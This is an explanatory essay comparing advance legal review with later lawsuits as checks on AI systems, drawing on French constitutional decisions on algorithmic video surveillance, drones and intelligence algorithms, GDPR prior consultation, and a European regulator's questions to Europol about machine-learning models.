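# Legal Review Before Deployment and Lawsuits Afterwards: Which Catches Harm from AI Systems?

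## What are the two ways of checking an AI system against the law?

The law can check an AI system before it is used or afterwards. In ex ante review, a court or a regulator examines a law before it takes effect, or a system before anyone uses it, and decides whether it may go ahead. In ex post litigation, someone sues after a system has been in use, claiming that it did harm. The two can overlap. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer for American lawmakers, classes licences and testing before release as preventive, and incident reports and duties to take content down as responsive. It classes tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, as both, because damages compensate the injured person and the prospect of paying them gives a company a reason to take care beforehand.

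For example, a city that already films its streets might add algorithmic video surveillance, which is software that analyses camera images in real time and alerts staff to events its makers programmed it to detect. Nice has such a system, which the Conseil d’État, France's highest administrative court, describes in its ruling *Municipality of Nice* (2026). During school hours, an algorithm continuously scans images from cameras at school entrances, detects illegally parked vehicles and alerts the municipal police. The city's aim was to keep the schools safe.

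Anyone checking whether such a scheme is lawful can look at the statute that permits it, the city's plan for using it, the software as a product, and what the software did to somebody.

### The statute, the plan, the product and the effect

French law lets public authorities film the streets for listed purposes, including detecting traffic offences. Nice argued that this permission also covered the software that analyses the footage. The Conseil d'État disagreed, ruling that the power to install cameras does not extend to systematic, automated analysis of the recordings unless the law expressly provides for it.

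Parliament had passed one in 2023, ahead of the Paris Olympics, as an experiment. It covered sporting, recreational and cultural events at particular risk of terrorism or serious violence, so it did not allow daily monitoring of school gates. Opposition deputies referred it to the Constitutional Council, which can judge a law against the constitution before the president signs it. They objected, among other things, that the law did not define the events the software would look for and that its criteria might discriminate. In the Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023), the judges upheld the experiment on condition that officials read one clause strictly. They reviewed only the text of the law, which banned facial recognition, barred any decision about an individual based on an alert alone, and left the list of events the software would look for to a later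 decree. Nobody could have asked the Council whether a given program could tell a brawl from a dancing crowd, because the case included no program.

A plan is narrower than a statute, since it belongs to one organisation in one place. Under European Union law, an organisation whose planned use of personal data is likely to put people at high risk must first write a data protection impact assessment, a study of those risks and of the measures against them. If the assessment shows a high risk that the organisation has not reduced, it must consult the data protection regulator before it starts, a step called prior consultation. Governments must also consult the regulator while they draft laws and decrees about personal data. Under the Olympic law, for instance, the government could issue the decree listing the events only after the French regulator, the CNIL, had given an opinion.

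A case in Nice shows how checking a planned system can work in practice. The CNIL inspected the city's premises on 5 April 2023. In November 2024 its president ordered the city to hand over an impact assessment and to submit the scheme for an opinion. The opinion, issued in May 2025, was that current law did not permit the school-entrance software. The city sued to have the opinion quashed and lost on 30 January 2026, nearly 34 months after the inspection. The court, the Conseil d'État, called the operation "proposed" in its ruling, but in its English summary, *Nice*, it referred to the system "as implemented by the municipality". If the summary is right, the consultation took place after the software was in place, though it should have come first.

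The CNIL objected to the Nice scheme because no statute allowed it, and the court's reasoning did not depend on how often the software misjudged a parked car. This bears on a worry about impact assessments that Kaminski (2023) raises in *The Developing Law of AI*. She describes risk regulation as assuming that society will use the technology and that regulators can fix its problems with limited changes, so the question of whether to use it at all tends to go unasked. The regulator did reach that question in Nice, but because the scheme lacked a statute, not because of the study of risks.

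A check on the product looks at what would be true in every city that buys it: how accurate it is, what data its makers trained it on, and whether a person can override it. The EU's AI Act works largely this way, attaching duties to systems that it classes as "high-risk". Nice argued that its software was not high-risk, but the Conseil d'État answered that this made no difference, because no French law allowed the processing. A product can therefore meet the rules for products while the planned use of it is unlawful. The Olympic law also set conditions for the product. Throughout its operation, the software had to let people verify that its criteria were objective and what data it processed, and it had to come with human oversight and a system for preventing and correcting bias. The Constitutional Council counted these conditions in the law's favour, but checking that a particular vendor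 met them fell to another body.

The effect comes last. Suppose the software flags a legally parked van (a false positive), and the police have it towed while the owner is making deliveries. Injury and civil-rights suits in the United States mostly begin at this point, when a particular person has suffered a loss on a particular date. The claimant must show what happened, why it was unlawful and that the defendant caused it, but gets discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. Curl and Rozenshtein mention suits alleging that chatbots contributed to the suicides of teenagers, and a suit against Clearview AI, which had scraped billions of photographs from the web to build a facial recognition database. The Clearview suit, brought under the privacy laws of Illinois and other states, ended in a $50 million settlement.

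Many AI harms are hard to sue over, though. Kaminski notes that they tend to be systemic, they occur at scale, their causes are hard to trace, and some are still only risks of future injury. Harms from camera software have most of these features. Under the French rule, an alert cannot by itself justify a decision, so a police officer always decides whether to stop someone, which makes it harder to trace the harm to the program. The thousands of passers-by scanned without an alert would struggle to show an injury, even if they object to the scanning itself.

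### Abstract and concrete review

Lawyers also distinguish abstract from concrete review, which is easy to confuse with the distinction between review before and after. In abstract review, a court judges the text of a law without a particular case or victim. In concrete review, it judges a law or practice as it affected a particular person. French writing on the constitution, such as *Le développement du contrôle a priori à travers l’émergence de la QPC* (2021), usually treats review before promulgation as abstract, because no one has yet applied the law, and review afterwards as concrete, because by then the law applies to actual facts and alongside other rules.

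Pfersmann (2010), in *Concrete Review as Indirect Constitutional Complaint in French Constitutional Law*, recounts that the 1958 constitution gave France only abstract review before promulgation, to keep Parliament within its powers. Once a statute was promulgated, no one could challenge it as unconstitutional. A 2008 reform, in force since March 2010, added the priority question, or QPC, which lets a party to a lawsuit challenge a law already in force.

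But the priority question combines concrete and abstract review. It is concrete on Pfersmann's definition because it starts in an actual dispute, with litigation, a statute relevant to it, and a judicial decision on whether that statute should apply. Once the question reaches the Constitutional Council, however, the Council rules on the provision itself, and a provision that fails is struck down for everyone. According to Service-Public's *What is a priority constitutionality issue (QPC)?*, the official guide for citizens, the court that receives the question must check that the Council has not already upheld the law, unless circumstances have changed. A law that passed abstract review in advance is thus partly shielded from concrete review later.

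The mismatch is even clearer in Germany, where the federal government, a state government or a quarter of the members of parliament can ask the constitutional court to review a statute already in force without an injured party in the case.

American courts have no equivalent of the French preview, but any of them can refuse to apply an unconstitutional statute in the case before it. They distinguish between facial challenges, which are aimed at a law as a whole, and as-applied challenges, which are aimed at its use against one party. Someone who thinks a city's camera ordinance is entirely void brings a facial challenge, while a demonstrator who says only that the police had no right to run the software on her march brings an as-applied one. Facial challenges are hard to win because, under the Supreme Court's 1987 decision in *United States v. Salerno*, the challenger must normally show that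 the law would not be valid in any circumstances. The test is looser for free speech, where it can be enough to show that the law reaches too much protected speech compared with its legitimate targets. That helps to explain why federal courts blocked the election-deepfake laws of California and Hawaii. Curl and Rozenshtein report that the judges reasoned that laws so broad could chill parody and satire. These challenges came after enactment, but the argument was about how the laws might affect speakers in general.

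| Check | When it happens | What the judge or regulator examines |
|---|---|---|
| Referral to the Constitutional Council | Before the law takes effect | The text; no victim |
| Prior consultation | Before use begins | One organisation's plan; no victim yet |
| German abstract review | Usually once the law is in force | The text; no victim |
| Priority question (QPC) | While the law is in force | The text, by way of one party's lawsuit |
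| Facial challenge | After enactment, sometimes before enforcement | The law as a whole |
| As-applied challenge | Usually after enforcement or a threat of it | The law's use against one party |
| Injury or civil-rights suit | After someone has used the system | What happened to a person or group |

Unlike the other entries in the table, prior consultation isn't really "abstract" or "concrete". It comes early, like the Council's review, but a regulator conducts it, and it deals with particular cameras at particular gates.

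A legal review can come before a law takes effect but after the software it covers is already in use. RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026) reported that on 14 August 2026 the Constitutional Council upheld most of a new security law known as RIPOST. *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), by La Quadrature du Net, a French digital-rights group that campaigns against the technology, says the law extends the camera experiment until 2030 and widens it from single events to the surroundings of buildings and public places at particular risk. Authorisations can now last three months, renewably, where the limit used to be one. The Council reviewed the new statute in advance, but prefects had already authorised the software's use around concerts and football matches. In 2023 the Council had allowed for a later review, noting that it could look at the scheme's constitutionality again in the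 light of an evaluation.

France has plenty of lawsuits and the United States has some advance checks, so the comparison is between legal instruments rather than countries. In its appeal brief against Marseille's contract for surveillance software, La Quadrature du Net (2023) treated the city's two months of silence as a refusal and argued that the contract would put every municipal camera under automated analysis. In Nice, claimants including the union federation Solidaires asked the local administrative court (Tribunal administratif) for an urgent order to stop the city using two named programs. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration reviews many medical devices before sale, including ones that contain AI. Kaminski points to a New York City law that requires audits of automated hiring tools and a Colorado law that makes public bodies file "accountability reports" on facial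 recognition.

### What it means to catch a harm

Which of these instruments catches more depends on what counts as a catch, and there are at least five candidates.

One is foreseeing the harm, which means naming it before it happens. The deputies who challenged the Olympic law did this when they warned of discrimination, but the Council upheld the law, so foreseeing a harm doesn't always prevent it. Curl and Rozenshtein think prediction is especially difficult for a technology with so many applications, and a reviewer who predicts badly may forbid things that would have hurt no one.

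Stopping is the second. The Nice opinion counts, even though it came late. A lawsuit could count too, because the prefect's decision to authorise camera software under the Olympic law is open to challenge before an urgent-applications judge, who can suspend it. Stopping is also the hardest of the five to measure, because a system that never runs leaves no victims to count, and nobody can be sure there would have been any.

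An inspection such as the one in April 2023, discovery in a lawsuit, or an official evaluation can also reveal a harm that is already under way. La Quadrature du Net recalls that the committee evaluating the Olympic experiment criticised the software's effectiveness and usefulness, without anyone having to sue.

Victims get compensation almost entirely through lawsuits and settlements, since a regulator's opinion does not award them money. Curl and Rozenshtein observe that victims bear the loss first and then have to recover it through proceedings that may be slow, costly and uncertain, which leaves out people who cannot afford a lawyer and groups whose individual losses are too small to justify a case. Rules that apply before deployment put the initial cost on developers, who typically pass it on to their customers.

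The fifth is deterring the next harm. Damages are the textbook method, but a ruling like the one against Nice could also deter other French cities that lack a statute for what they want to do. How well such rulings deter is an empirical question, and at least one sign is discouraging. Some French supermarkets use software that analyses shoppers' movements. La Quadrature du Net reports that shops are still installing it on a massive scale, even though the Conseil d'État and the CNIL have both found it illegal.

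## What does France's Constitutional Council check before a law takes effect?

French shops that analyse their customers' movements still have no statute that authorises this. In 2026 a deputy, Paul Midy, tried to add an authorisation to the RIPOST security law, but according to La Quadrature du Net, the joint committee of deputies and senators left his amendment out. If it had stayed in, opponents could have asked the Constitutional Council to strike it down before the president signed the law.

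### From referral to ruling

The Council has nine appointed members, and it examines an ordinary law in advance only when someone entitled to refer it does so. The president of the Republic, the prime minister and the presidents of the two chambers have had that right since 1958. A reform of 1974 gave it to any 60 deputies or 60 senators, who now make most of the referrals. LCP's *Conseil constitutionnel*, a report by the parliamentary television channel, puts the total at about twenty laws a year. Several parties may refer the same law. The president of the Senate, the prime minister, deputies and senators all referred the 2026 law on assisted dying, according to AP-HP's *Décision n° 2026-910 DC du 14 août 2026* (2026), a note from the Paris public hospitals. A law that nobody refers takes effect without this review. (The letters DC in a decision's number mark a review before promulgation,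 and QPC marks a priority question.)

The Council then has one month to rule, or eight days if the government claims urgency, and the president cannot promulgate the law in the meantime. Deputies referred the Olympic law on 17 April 2023. The government filed its written observations on 10 May, and the Council ruled a week later, on 17 May. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2026-906 DC du 23 juillet 2026* (2026), about a law on security and administrative detention, followed a similar timetable, with the referral on 23 June, the observations on 6 July and the ruling on 23 July. According to LCP, the whole institution employs slightly fewer than 80 people.

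Outsiders can write to the Council, though it has no duty to answer them. In 2023 five associations, including La Quadrature du Net (2023), sent a paper on the camera article and other parts of the Olympic law. In 2025 the same group wrote about a law on drug trafficking. Its letter, *Contribution extérieure sur la loi* (Levain, 2025), is dated 27 May, sixteen days before the ruling.

The judges work from documents. Their Olympic decision opens with a list of the texts they consulted, including the constitution, seven legal codes, the data protection act and one of their own earlier rulings. They also heard the deputies who had brought the case and the rapporteur, the Council member who prepares it. The Council's staff compiled a file of background texts, the Conseil constitutionnel's *Dossier documentaire* (2023), with a part on the camera article. The decision's list includes no software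 test, and the state had not yet chosen its suppliers.

The Council may approve the law or strike down all or part of it. It may also approve a provision with a reservation of interpretation, making the provision constitutional only if officials and courts read it as the Council states. Vie publique's official explainer, *Les réserves d'interprétation du Conseil constitutionnel*, cites an estimate by Olivier Dutheillet de Lamothe, a former member, that about a quarter of decisions contain a reservation. He adds that reservations give the judges an alternative to either striking down a provision or rejecting the challenge to it.

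LCP's *Fin de vie, loi agricole, réseaux sociaux…* reports that on 14 August 2026 the Council upheld the assisted-dying law with three reservations. One concerns patients under legal guardianship. The law required doctors to ask the guardian's opinion, and the Council added that they must take it into account. The same day it struck down a ban on social networks for children under 15 and removed from the RIPOST law a rule letting police officers act under pseudonyms. According to Boursorama's *Tous les policiers et gendarmes sous pseudonyme?* (2026), the judges found the rule's scope too imprecise, and within five days the interior minister had asked his staff for a new draft.

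The Council also removes provisions for a purely procedural reason. Under article 45 of the constitution, an amendment must have at least an indirect link with the bill. An amendment with no such link is called a "legislative rider", and the Council can strike it out without considering its content. In the Conseil constitutionnel's *Rapport d'activité 2024* (2024), its then president, Laurent Fabius, recalled that 32 of the 86 articles of an immigration law had been struck out as riders. Because the Council has not ruled on a rider's content, the government is free to reintroduce the measure in a more suitable bill.

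### Proportionality, and what the judges leave to Parliament

When a law restricts a liberty, the Council asks whether the restriction suits its aim and is necessary and proportionate. With security laws, it usually speaks of "reconciling" two constitutional demands, the prevention of breaches of public order and the right to privacy, which it derives from the Declaration of 1789. In practice, the judges look at whom a power covers, where and for how long it applies, who authorises it, and where someone can complain.

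The social-network ban failed this test in *Décision n° 2026-911 DC du 14 août 2026* (2026), issued 22 days after the referral. According to LCP, the judges accepted that the constitution requires the protection of children, but found that the ban restricted free expression disproportionately because it was broad enough to reach services whose risks to minors nobody had established. So the Council does sometimes ask whether there is evidence of a danger.

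The Council is much more reluctant to assess whether a technique works. The Olympic law also allowed genetic tests on athletes to detect doping, and the Council held that it could not use current science to question Parliament's choices unless they were "manifestly" unsuited to the aim. It upheld the tests "in the current state" of scientific knowledge and technique, which leaves room for a different ruling if the science changes.

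The Council also does not check laws against treaties or European law before promulgation. It gave this answer when the deputies complained that the Olympic law ignored the European rules on artificial intelligence, which were still in draft. A statute on AI can therefore pass the Council and still conflict with the EU's AI Act, and other courts would have to rule on that conflict.

### Automated decisions and drones

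The Council has ruled on surveillance technology since 1995, when it allowed video surveillance subject to safeguards. The Assemblée nationale cited that decision in a 2026 report on cameras in shops. The Council's first substantial ruling on algorithms was decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018. Senators had challenged a data protection law that let public bodies make decisions about individuals by algorithm alone.

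The Council upheld the provision because of the conditions attached to it. The algorithm could apply only rules and criteria defined in advance, and it could not use sensitive data such as a person's health or political opinions. The notice of the decision had to mention the algorithm, and the person could ask for its main characteristics. The administration could not rely on the algorithm alone if a legally protected secret prevented it from disclosing how the algorithm worked. Anyone who appealed was entitled to a new decision that was not based solely on the algorithm.

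The judges also held that the public body must control the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain to the person, in detail and in intelligible form, how it was applied to them. They therefore held that a public body may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without that body's control and validation.

The Council made this rule for a whole class of software without seeing an example. The rule excludes systems that keep learning in use while nobody checks the changes. It does not exclude a model that engineers train once, freeze and approve, although the duty to explain its result in detail might still rule it out if nobody can say why it gave a particular applicant a certain score.

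The Council next considered drones in decision 2021-817 DC of 20 May 2021, on a law about "global security". It reasoned that the law needed particular safeguards because drones can film very large numbers of people without being noticed and follow them over a wide area. It struck down the drone scheme because it found too few safeguards. The police could use drones to investigate any offence, however minor. For keeping order, Parliament had set no limit on the duration, the area or the number of drones in the air. In the Conseil constitutionnel's report for 2021, Fabius described the ruling on that law as a balance between public order and liberties that left the state able to prevent disorder.

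Parliament passed tighter rules within a year. In January 2022, in decision 2021-834 DC, the Council approved most of them, struck down the use of drones by municipal police, and added reservations. One reservation stopped the police from getting round the ban on facial recognition aboard drones by running the images through separate software on the ground. In this case, advance review changed what the police could do, and the judges could find the faults just by reading the law.

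### The Olympic cameras

In its 2023 decision on algorithmic video surveillance, 2023-850 DC, the Council started from the same point as in the drone ruling. It observed that although the software did not change how cameras collected images, it greatly increased the amount and precision of the information that could be drawn from them. The law therefore needed particular safeguards, and the Council examined them one by one.

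| Safeguard on which the Council relied | Who has to make it work |
|---|---|
| Only for sporting, recreational or cultural events at particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people; a risk to property alone is not enough | The prefect, the state's representative in each department |
| A reasoned authorisation naming the operator, event, area and duration | The prefect, subject to the administrative courts |
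| One month at most, renewable only while the conditions still hold | The prefect |
| Notice to the public, unless circumstances rule it out or it would defeat the purpose | The interior minister, for general information |
| Detection only of events that a decree lists in advance | The government, after the data protection regulator's opinion |
| No facial recognition, no biometric data, no automatic links to other files | The government, by listing only events that software can detect without them |
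| An alert only, which cannot by itself justify a decision or a prosecution | Police, emergency services and transport security staff |
| Criteria open to checking, human control, and a system to prevent and correct bias | The state, its suppliers and the operators |
| An end date of 31 March 2025, followed by an evaluation | Parliament |

The law said that a prefect who found the conditions for an authorisation no longer held "may" suspend or end it. The Council's only reservation was that, to protect privacy, the prefect must end it immediately. This addresses the risk of an authorisation staying in force after the crowd has left, though not whether the software works, and it depends on prefects noticing and acting.

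The deputies argued that the trial ran too long, since the Games would be over in September 2024. The Council answered that the law covered other events too and set a precise end date. The deputies also objected that the law did not define the events to be detected. The Council allowed the government to list them by decree, provided that they really did point to a risk of terrorism or serious harm. It could not settle that from the text, but courts could check it later. The government issued the list in August 2023. It has eight items, including abandoned objects, fires, crowd surges and a person lying on the ground.

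The deputies' third objection was that software could not recognise certain events without processing biometric data, which the law banned. An engineer could have tested this claim. The Council instead made the government responsible for choosing only events that software could detect without such data. The government therefore had to leave out any event for which the deputies were right, but nobody had found out whether there were any.

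The Council gave the discrimination complaint even less attention. It relied on the bias safeguard and otherwise only listed equality before the law among the principles that the article did not breach. When the law took effect, it was still unknown whether a given program would flag some groups more than others.

### A rider, and an algorithm for the intelligence services

The trial expired on 31 March 2025. Parliament had already voted to extend it into 2027, in a law on safety in public transport. The Council struck out the extension on 24 April 2025, in decision 2025-878 DC, because it had no link, even indirect, with the transport bill as first tabled. For the moment, prefects had no law under which to authorise the software. The Council did not address what the evaluation implied for the scheme's constitutionality, a question it had reserved in 2023.

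Seven weeks later, in decision 2025-885 DC of 12 June 2025, the Council did rule on the substance of an algorithmic power. France's intelligence services may run automated processing on communications data to detect threats, a technique lawyers call "the algorithm". According to a Sénat report, it began as a trial in 2015 and became permanent in 2021. The 2021 law also added full web addresses to the data. Deputies who wanted to reverse this argued in an Assemblée nationale amendment that web addresses are "mixed" data, because they often reveal what someone was reading as well as which site they visited.

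Article 15 of the 2025 law on drug trafficking would have extended the use of the algorithm to organised crime, but the Council ruled it unconstitutional. In their statement *Loi Narcotrafic*, the opposition deputies Amirshahi and Regol (2025) count it among three articles struck down wholly or partly, and say it would have seriously invaded privacy through the mass processing of web addresses. According to the Senate's report, the ruling is why Parliament had to rewrite the algorithm's legal framework. The judges could rule this way without knowing how accurate the algorithm was, because they objected to the kind of data it processed.

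Other bodies can examine more than the Constitutional Council can. The Délégation parlementaire au renseignement (2026), a small committee of deputies and senators that oversees intelligence work, reported in May that it had examined the algorithms in use.

### From 2025 to 2030

Article 35 of the bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics proposed reviving the camera trial. One speaker in the law committee of the Assemblée nationale wanted the experiment to continue, arguing that the 2023 timetable had been too short to test the software fairly, but noted that the dates in the text did not cover the 2030 Games. In the Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du mercredi 17 décembre 2025* (2025), the deputy Jean-François Coulomme attacked the article as mass surveillance. Parliament passed the measure, making the trial lawful again until 2027.

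Within months, on 12 May 2026, a bill to bring the technology into general use reached the Senate, the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi visant à généraliser la vidéoprotection algorithmique* (2026). Eight days later, senators were debating article 19 of the RIPOST bill, whose heading in the Sénat's *Projet de loi visant à offrir des réponses immédiates* (2026) refers to a "prolongation" and widening of the trial.

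The evaluation did have a brief effect here. On 18 June the Assembly's law committee deleted the article by adopting *Amendement n°CL318* (Vicot, Saulignac and colleagues, 2026), which relied on the evaluation's findings. The government then tabled its own amendment with an end date of 2030. Socialist deputies tried to change the date to 2027 in a sub-amendment recorded by the Assemblée nationale, but the final law has 2030. The camera clause became article 50.

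Article 50 loosens three of the safeguards in the table above: the tie to particular events, the one-month limit and the end date. Prefects can renew an authorisation for as long as the threat persists. La Quadrature du Net adds that a ministerial order will set the list of exposed buildings, which was still unknown in September 2026.

The Council approved most of the law in decision 2026-915 DC, but that does not settle whether it examined article 50, which matters a great deal to anyone who wants to challenge the article in court. In a referral, the judges rule on the articles that someone has challenged, and on others only if they choose to raise them, so they can uphold a law without discussing every clause. La Quadrature du Net, which followed the camera clause closely, reports the law's approval but does not say that the Council examined that clause.

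### The way back in

Once a law is in force, a priority question can bring it back to the Council. As the Conseil d'État has restated, an earlier decision blocks the question only if the Council declared the provision constitutional in both its reasoning and its formal ruling. The provision must also apply to the dispute, and the question must be new or serious. The Council's *Lettre d'actualité de la QPC* (2024) notes that a party can raise a priority question for the first time at the final appeal, where a specialist advocate may see something that everyone before had missed.

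The Council decides fairly quickly once a question reaches it. In a case about secret evidence in administrative courts, the Conseil d'État sent the question on 18 April, according to the Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2025-1147 QPC du 11 juillet 2025* (2025), and the Council struck the provision down twelve weeks later. The lawsuit behind a question may have been running for much longer.

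The leading example involving an algorithm is Parcoursup, the national platform through which school-leavers apply to university. Universities could use their own software to help sort applications. A March 2018 law let rejected applicants ask for the criteria and reasons behind their rejection, but it gave no one else that right, including the student union UNEF, which wanted to see the sorting methods. UNEF sued and raised a priority question.

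In decision 2020-834 QPC of 3 April 2020, the Council accepted that universities could keep their deliberations secret, but held that denying outsiders all access once admissions were over would be disproportionate. It upheld the law with the reservation that, after each round, every institution must publish its criteria and state how far it used algorithms to apply them. The judges still did not inspect any sorting software. The lawsuit added a party with a concrete grievance and led to a duty that lets others examine how applicants are sorted.

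The Council reviews a provision it has already cleared only if circumstances have changed. In 2009 it defined this as a change, since its earlier decision, in the constitutional rules or in the legal or factual circumstances that affect the provision's scope. New facts can therefore justify a second review. The Council upheld the rules on police custody in 1993. In July 2010 it agreed to review them again, partly because the police had placed people in custody more than 790,000 times in 2009 and the number of officers with the power to do so had doubled, from 25,000 to 50,000. It then struck down the rules it had upheld in 1993.

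Disappointing field results from the cameras would arguably count in the same way. When the Council left room in 2023 for a later review, it also told Parliament to weigh the scheme's effectiveness against the intrusion on privacy before making the trial permanent. It is harder to call an intrusion proportionate if it prevents very little.

The argument has weak points, though. The custody figures showed that the police were using the same power on a far larger scale. A poor evaluation shows that the software never did what Parliament hoped, which looks more like a discovery than a change. The Council's 2023 remark also concerned Parliament's decision about what to do next, and Parliament has so far chosen another trial each time.

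Timing may matter more than either point. Only changes since the last clearance count, and deputies were already citing the evaluation in June 2026. If the Council examined article 50 that August, a challenger would need results that were not known then. If it did not, the parts that are new in 2026, such as the three-month authorisations and the surroundings of buildings, can be challenged through a priority question without any change of circumstances. Someone would first have to bring a case in which those parts apply, most likely against a prefect's authorisation.

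The Council can also review a law already in force without a lawsuit. Since a 1985 ruling on a state of emergency in New Caledonia, it has accepted that it may do so when a new law amends the existing one, adds to it or affects its scope. Every extension of the camera trial therefore gives 60 deputies or 60 senators a chance to ask the Council to review the original scheme again, in light of whatever the evaluators have learned since.

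## What does prior consultation with a European regulator check?

Unlike the Constitutional Council, which reads the text of a law, a data protection regulator can read the plan for a particular system, including where its data come from, how often it errs and who checks its output, if somebody submits the plan. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, uses the term prior consultation for two duties, both in Article 36.

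### Draft laws and planned systems

Article 36(4) requires the government to consult the regulator on draft laws and decrees. The regulator may object that a measure is unwise as well as unlawful, but the government can usually ignore the advice. Ireland's Data Protection Commission commented on more than 77 pieces of proposed national legislation in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions and agencies, answered 145 requests from the European Commission about draft laws and agreements that year, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). In August 2026 it commented on a plan to reform the rules for Europol, the EU's police agency, and called for robust safeguards and real oversight, according to Eunews' *Europol* (2026).

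Governments do not always consult regulators on draft laws. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, summarised their experience between January 2022 and August 2025 in a review of the EU's rules on police data (EDPB, 2026). In 11 of the 27 countries, the regulator reported that the government had not systematically consulted it on draft police laws. The EDPS also complained in 2025 that the Commission had prepared the public information campaign for a new border database without consulting the regulators, although the law that created the database required it.

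Article 36(1) contains the other duty, which falls on the organisation that will use the data, whether a company, a hospital or a city.

### From impact assessment to answer

A hospital that wants software to read patients' records and rank who should get a follow-up call must first work out whether it needs an impact assessment. Article 35 of the GDPR requires one where high risk is likely, and names some cases that always need one, including large-scale use of health data and large-scale monitoring of public places. National regulators add their own lists, so the same software may need an assessment in one country and not in another. Pandit and Rintamäki (2024), in *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA*, counted 94 distinct conditions across the GDPR, the Board's guidelines and 30 national lists.

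The hospital then describes what the software does with the records, the legal basis for this, and why less data would not achieve the same aim. For each risk, it lists the source, threat, likelihood, severity and effect on patients, and the measures it will take. The Board has published a draft template for this assessment. According to Mondaq's *EDPB publishes draft DPIA template for public consultation*, organisations would have to separate the risks of a system that works as designed from the risks of accidents, and state whether each countermeasure is planned, partly in place or complete.

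The residual risk is the risk that remains after the hospital has taken its measures. Encryption may make a leak of the records unlikely, for example, but the software may rank people low because they seldom see a doctor and have little in their records, and the hospital may have no remedy for that. If the residual risk is high, the hospital has to consult the regulator.

The article itself is worded more broadly, covering processing that would be high-risk "in the absence of measures" to reduce the risk. Read literally, this includes almost every plan that needs an impact assessment. Regulators read it more narrowly. The EDPS says the duty arises only when a high risk is still likely after the organisation has identified its countermeasures. The narrow reading keeps the number of cases manageable, but it also makes the duty depend on how much the organisation trusts its own safeguards.

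The regulator has eight weeks to answer after the request arrives and can take six more if the plan is complex. It can pause the deadline while it waits for missing information. If it thinks the plan would break the law, for instance because the hospital has overlooked a risk, it must give written advice. It may also use any of its ordinary powers, up to a ban.

Osiej and Czarnecki (2020), in *The requests for prior consultation*, an article for a Polish data protection portal, argue that consulting the regulator practically eliminates an organisation's risk of a later objection. That seems too generous, because under the GDPR's preamble a regulator that doesn't respond within the eight weeks can still forbid the processing afterwards. Consultation therefore protects both the organisation and the public less than a licence would.

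Organisations that run a system together cannot share one consultation. The European Central Bank asked in 2025 whether a national banking authority could consult on behalf of both, and the EDPS answered that each must go to its own regulator. The same holds when Europol analyses data jointly with national police forces, so one shared tool may need several reviews.

### The versions for police forces and for Europol

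| Rules | What triggers the duty to consult | Time for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, for most organisations | An impact assessment that leaves a high risk | Eight weeks, plus six |
| Law Enforcement Directive, for police and prosecutors | The same, or a type of processing that is high-risk in itself, especially with new technology | Six weeks, plus a month |
| Europol's rules as they stood in 2021 | Sensitive data, or a type of processing with specific risks | Two months |

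Under the police version of prior consultation, a force that buys face recognition software may have to consult the regulator even if it judges its safeguards good enough, because the technique alone can trigger the duty. Regulators may also publish a list of operations that always require consultation, but the EDPB found that only eight of the 27 had done so.

Police forces or other law enforcement bodies used the procedure in 16 countries over those 44 months, but not in the other 11. Nine regulators answered requests about new technologies such as AI, biometrics and face recognition cameras, and six answered requests about fixed cameras, body cameras or other surveillance. The police in the 11 countries without requests very likely introduced something risky in those nearly four years.

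### Few requests, and why

Under the GDPR itself, the number of requests for prior consultation varies so much between countries that it can hardly reflect differences in risk. In 2020 Osiej and Czarnecki asked the regulators how many they had received. Finland reported 90, Croatia 35, Sweden 30, the United Kingdom ten, Latvia and Iceland five each, and Germany one. Poland's regulator had not given advice on any request. The first it received, in October 2018, failed on formalities such as a faulty power of attorney, and several later letters were ordinary questions mislabelled as requests for consultation.

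The two lawyers suspected that fear of fines kept organisations from requesting consultation. Finland had imposed five fines and Germany 26, which fits that explanation, but the United Kingdom had imposed only three and still received few requests. The lawyers conceded that they had too little data to show a cause.

Regulators gave a different explanation to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), which interviewed 70 of their staff across all 27 EU countries between June 2022 and June 2023. FRA's *GDPR in practice* (2024) reports that they receive very few requests for prior consultation and see few impact assessments. They thought organisations often know a risk exists but don't understand what it involves or how to prevent it, and found this especially striking among developers of AI systems. Some also recalled public bodies that had started using data without consulting the regulator,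 because they feared or distrusted it.

The low number of consultation requests points more to missing impact assessments than to successful ones. If organisations had assessed their plans thoroughly and cut the risks, regulators would see plenty of assessments and few requests, but the interviewees reported a shortage of both. Their evidence is an impression from only one side of the process, and nobody knows how many risky plans there were to begin with.

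The weak point of the procedure is that the organisation itself decides whether the regulator sees its plan. It decides whether it needs an impact assessment, writes it, and estimates how well its own safeguards work. If it is too optimistic, it never consults the regulator. Candour also carries a risk, because consulting means giving a detailed account of its most worrying project to the body that can fine it. The GDPR allows fines of up to €10 million, or 2% of worldwide turnover if that is higher, for skipping a required assessment or consultation, but the regulator first has to find out, as it did in Nice through an inspection.

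FRA's interviewees said that regulators have little time to start their own investigations because they must handle complaints. Ireland's regulator, which has a staff of 295, received 16,160 new cases in 2025, 45% more than the year before.

### Europol's machine-learning models

A consultation between Europol and the EDPS shows what a regulator asks when an AI plan does reach it. In 2020 police forces hacked EncroChat, an encrypted phone service that criminals used, and Europol kept a copy of more than 60 million messages. Solomon's *Hungry for data* (2025), a joint investigation with Computer Weekly and Netzpolitik, reports that Europol planned to train seven machine-learning models on the messages to flag suspicious conversations.

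In October 2020 Europol informally asked the EDPS whether it needed prior consultation to use machine learning, a new technique, to sort decrypted messages in a single investigation. The rules exempted individual operations but covered new IT systems and substantial changes to them. EDPS staff answered in November that this use of machine learning was a substantial change. Computer Weekly reports that Europol at first resisted the procedure. The EDPS received Europol's impact assessment in January 2021.

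The EDPS's *Opinion on a prior consultation requested by Europol* (2022, dated 5 March 2021) raises questions that the Constitutional Council left to others. Europol wanted to use one face-matching model without further training, and cited an accuracy of 99.8% on a public set of photographs. The supervisor asked whether that figure held for people of different ethnicities and ages. He also asked how Europol would keep any bias in its case files from passing into a language model it planned to train further on them. He wanted Europol to label the models' output so that staff could trace a mistake through the databases after others had copied it.

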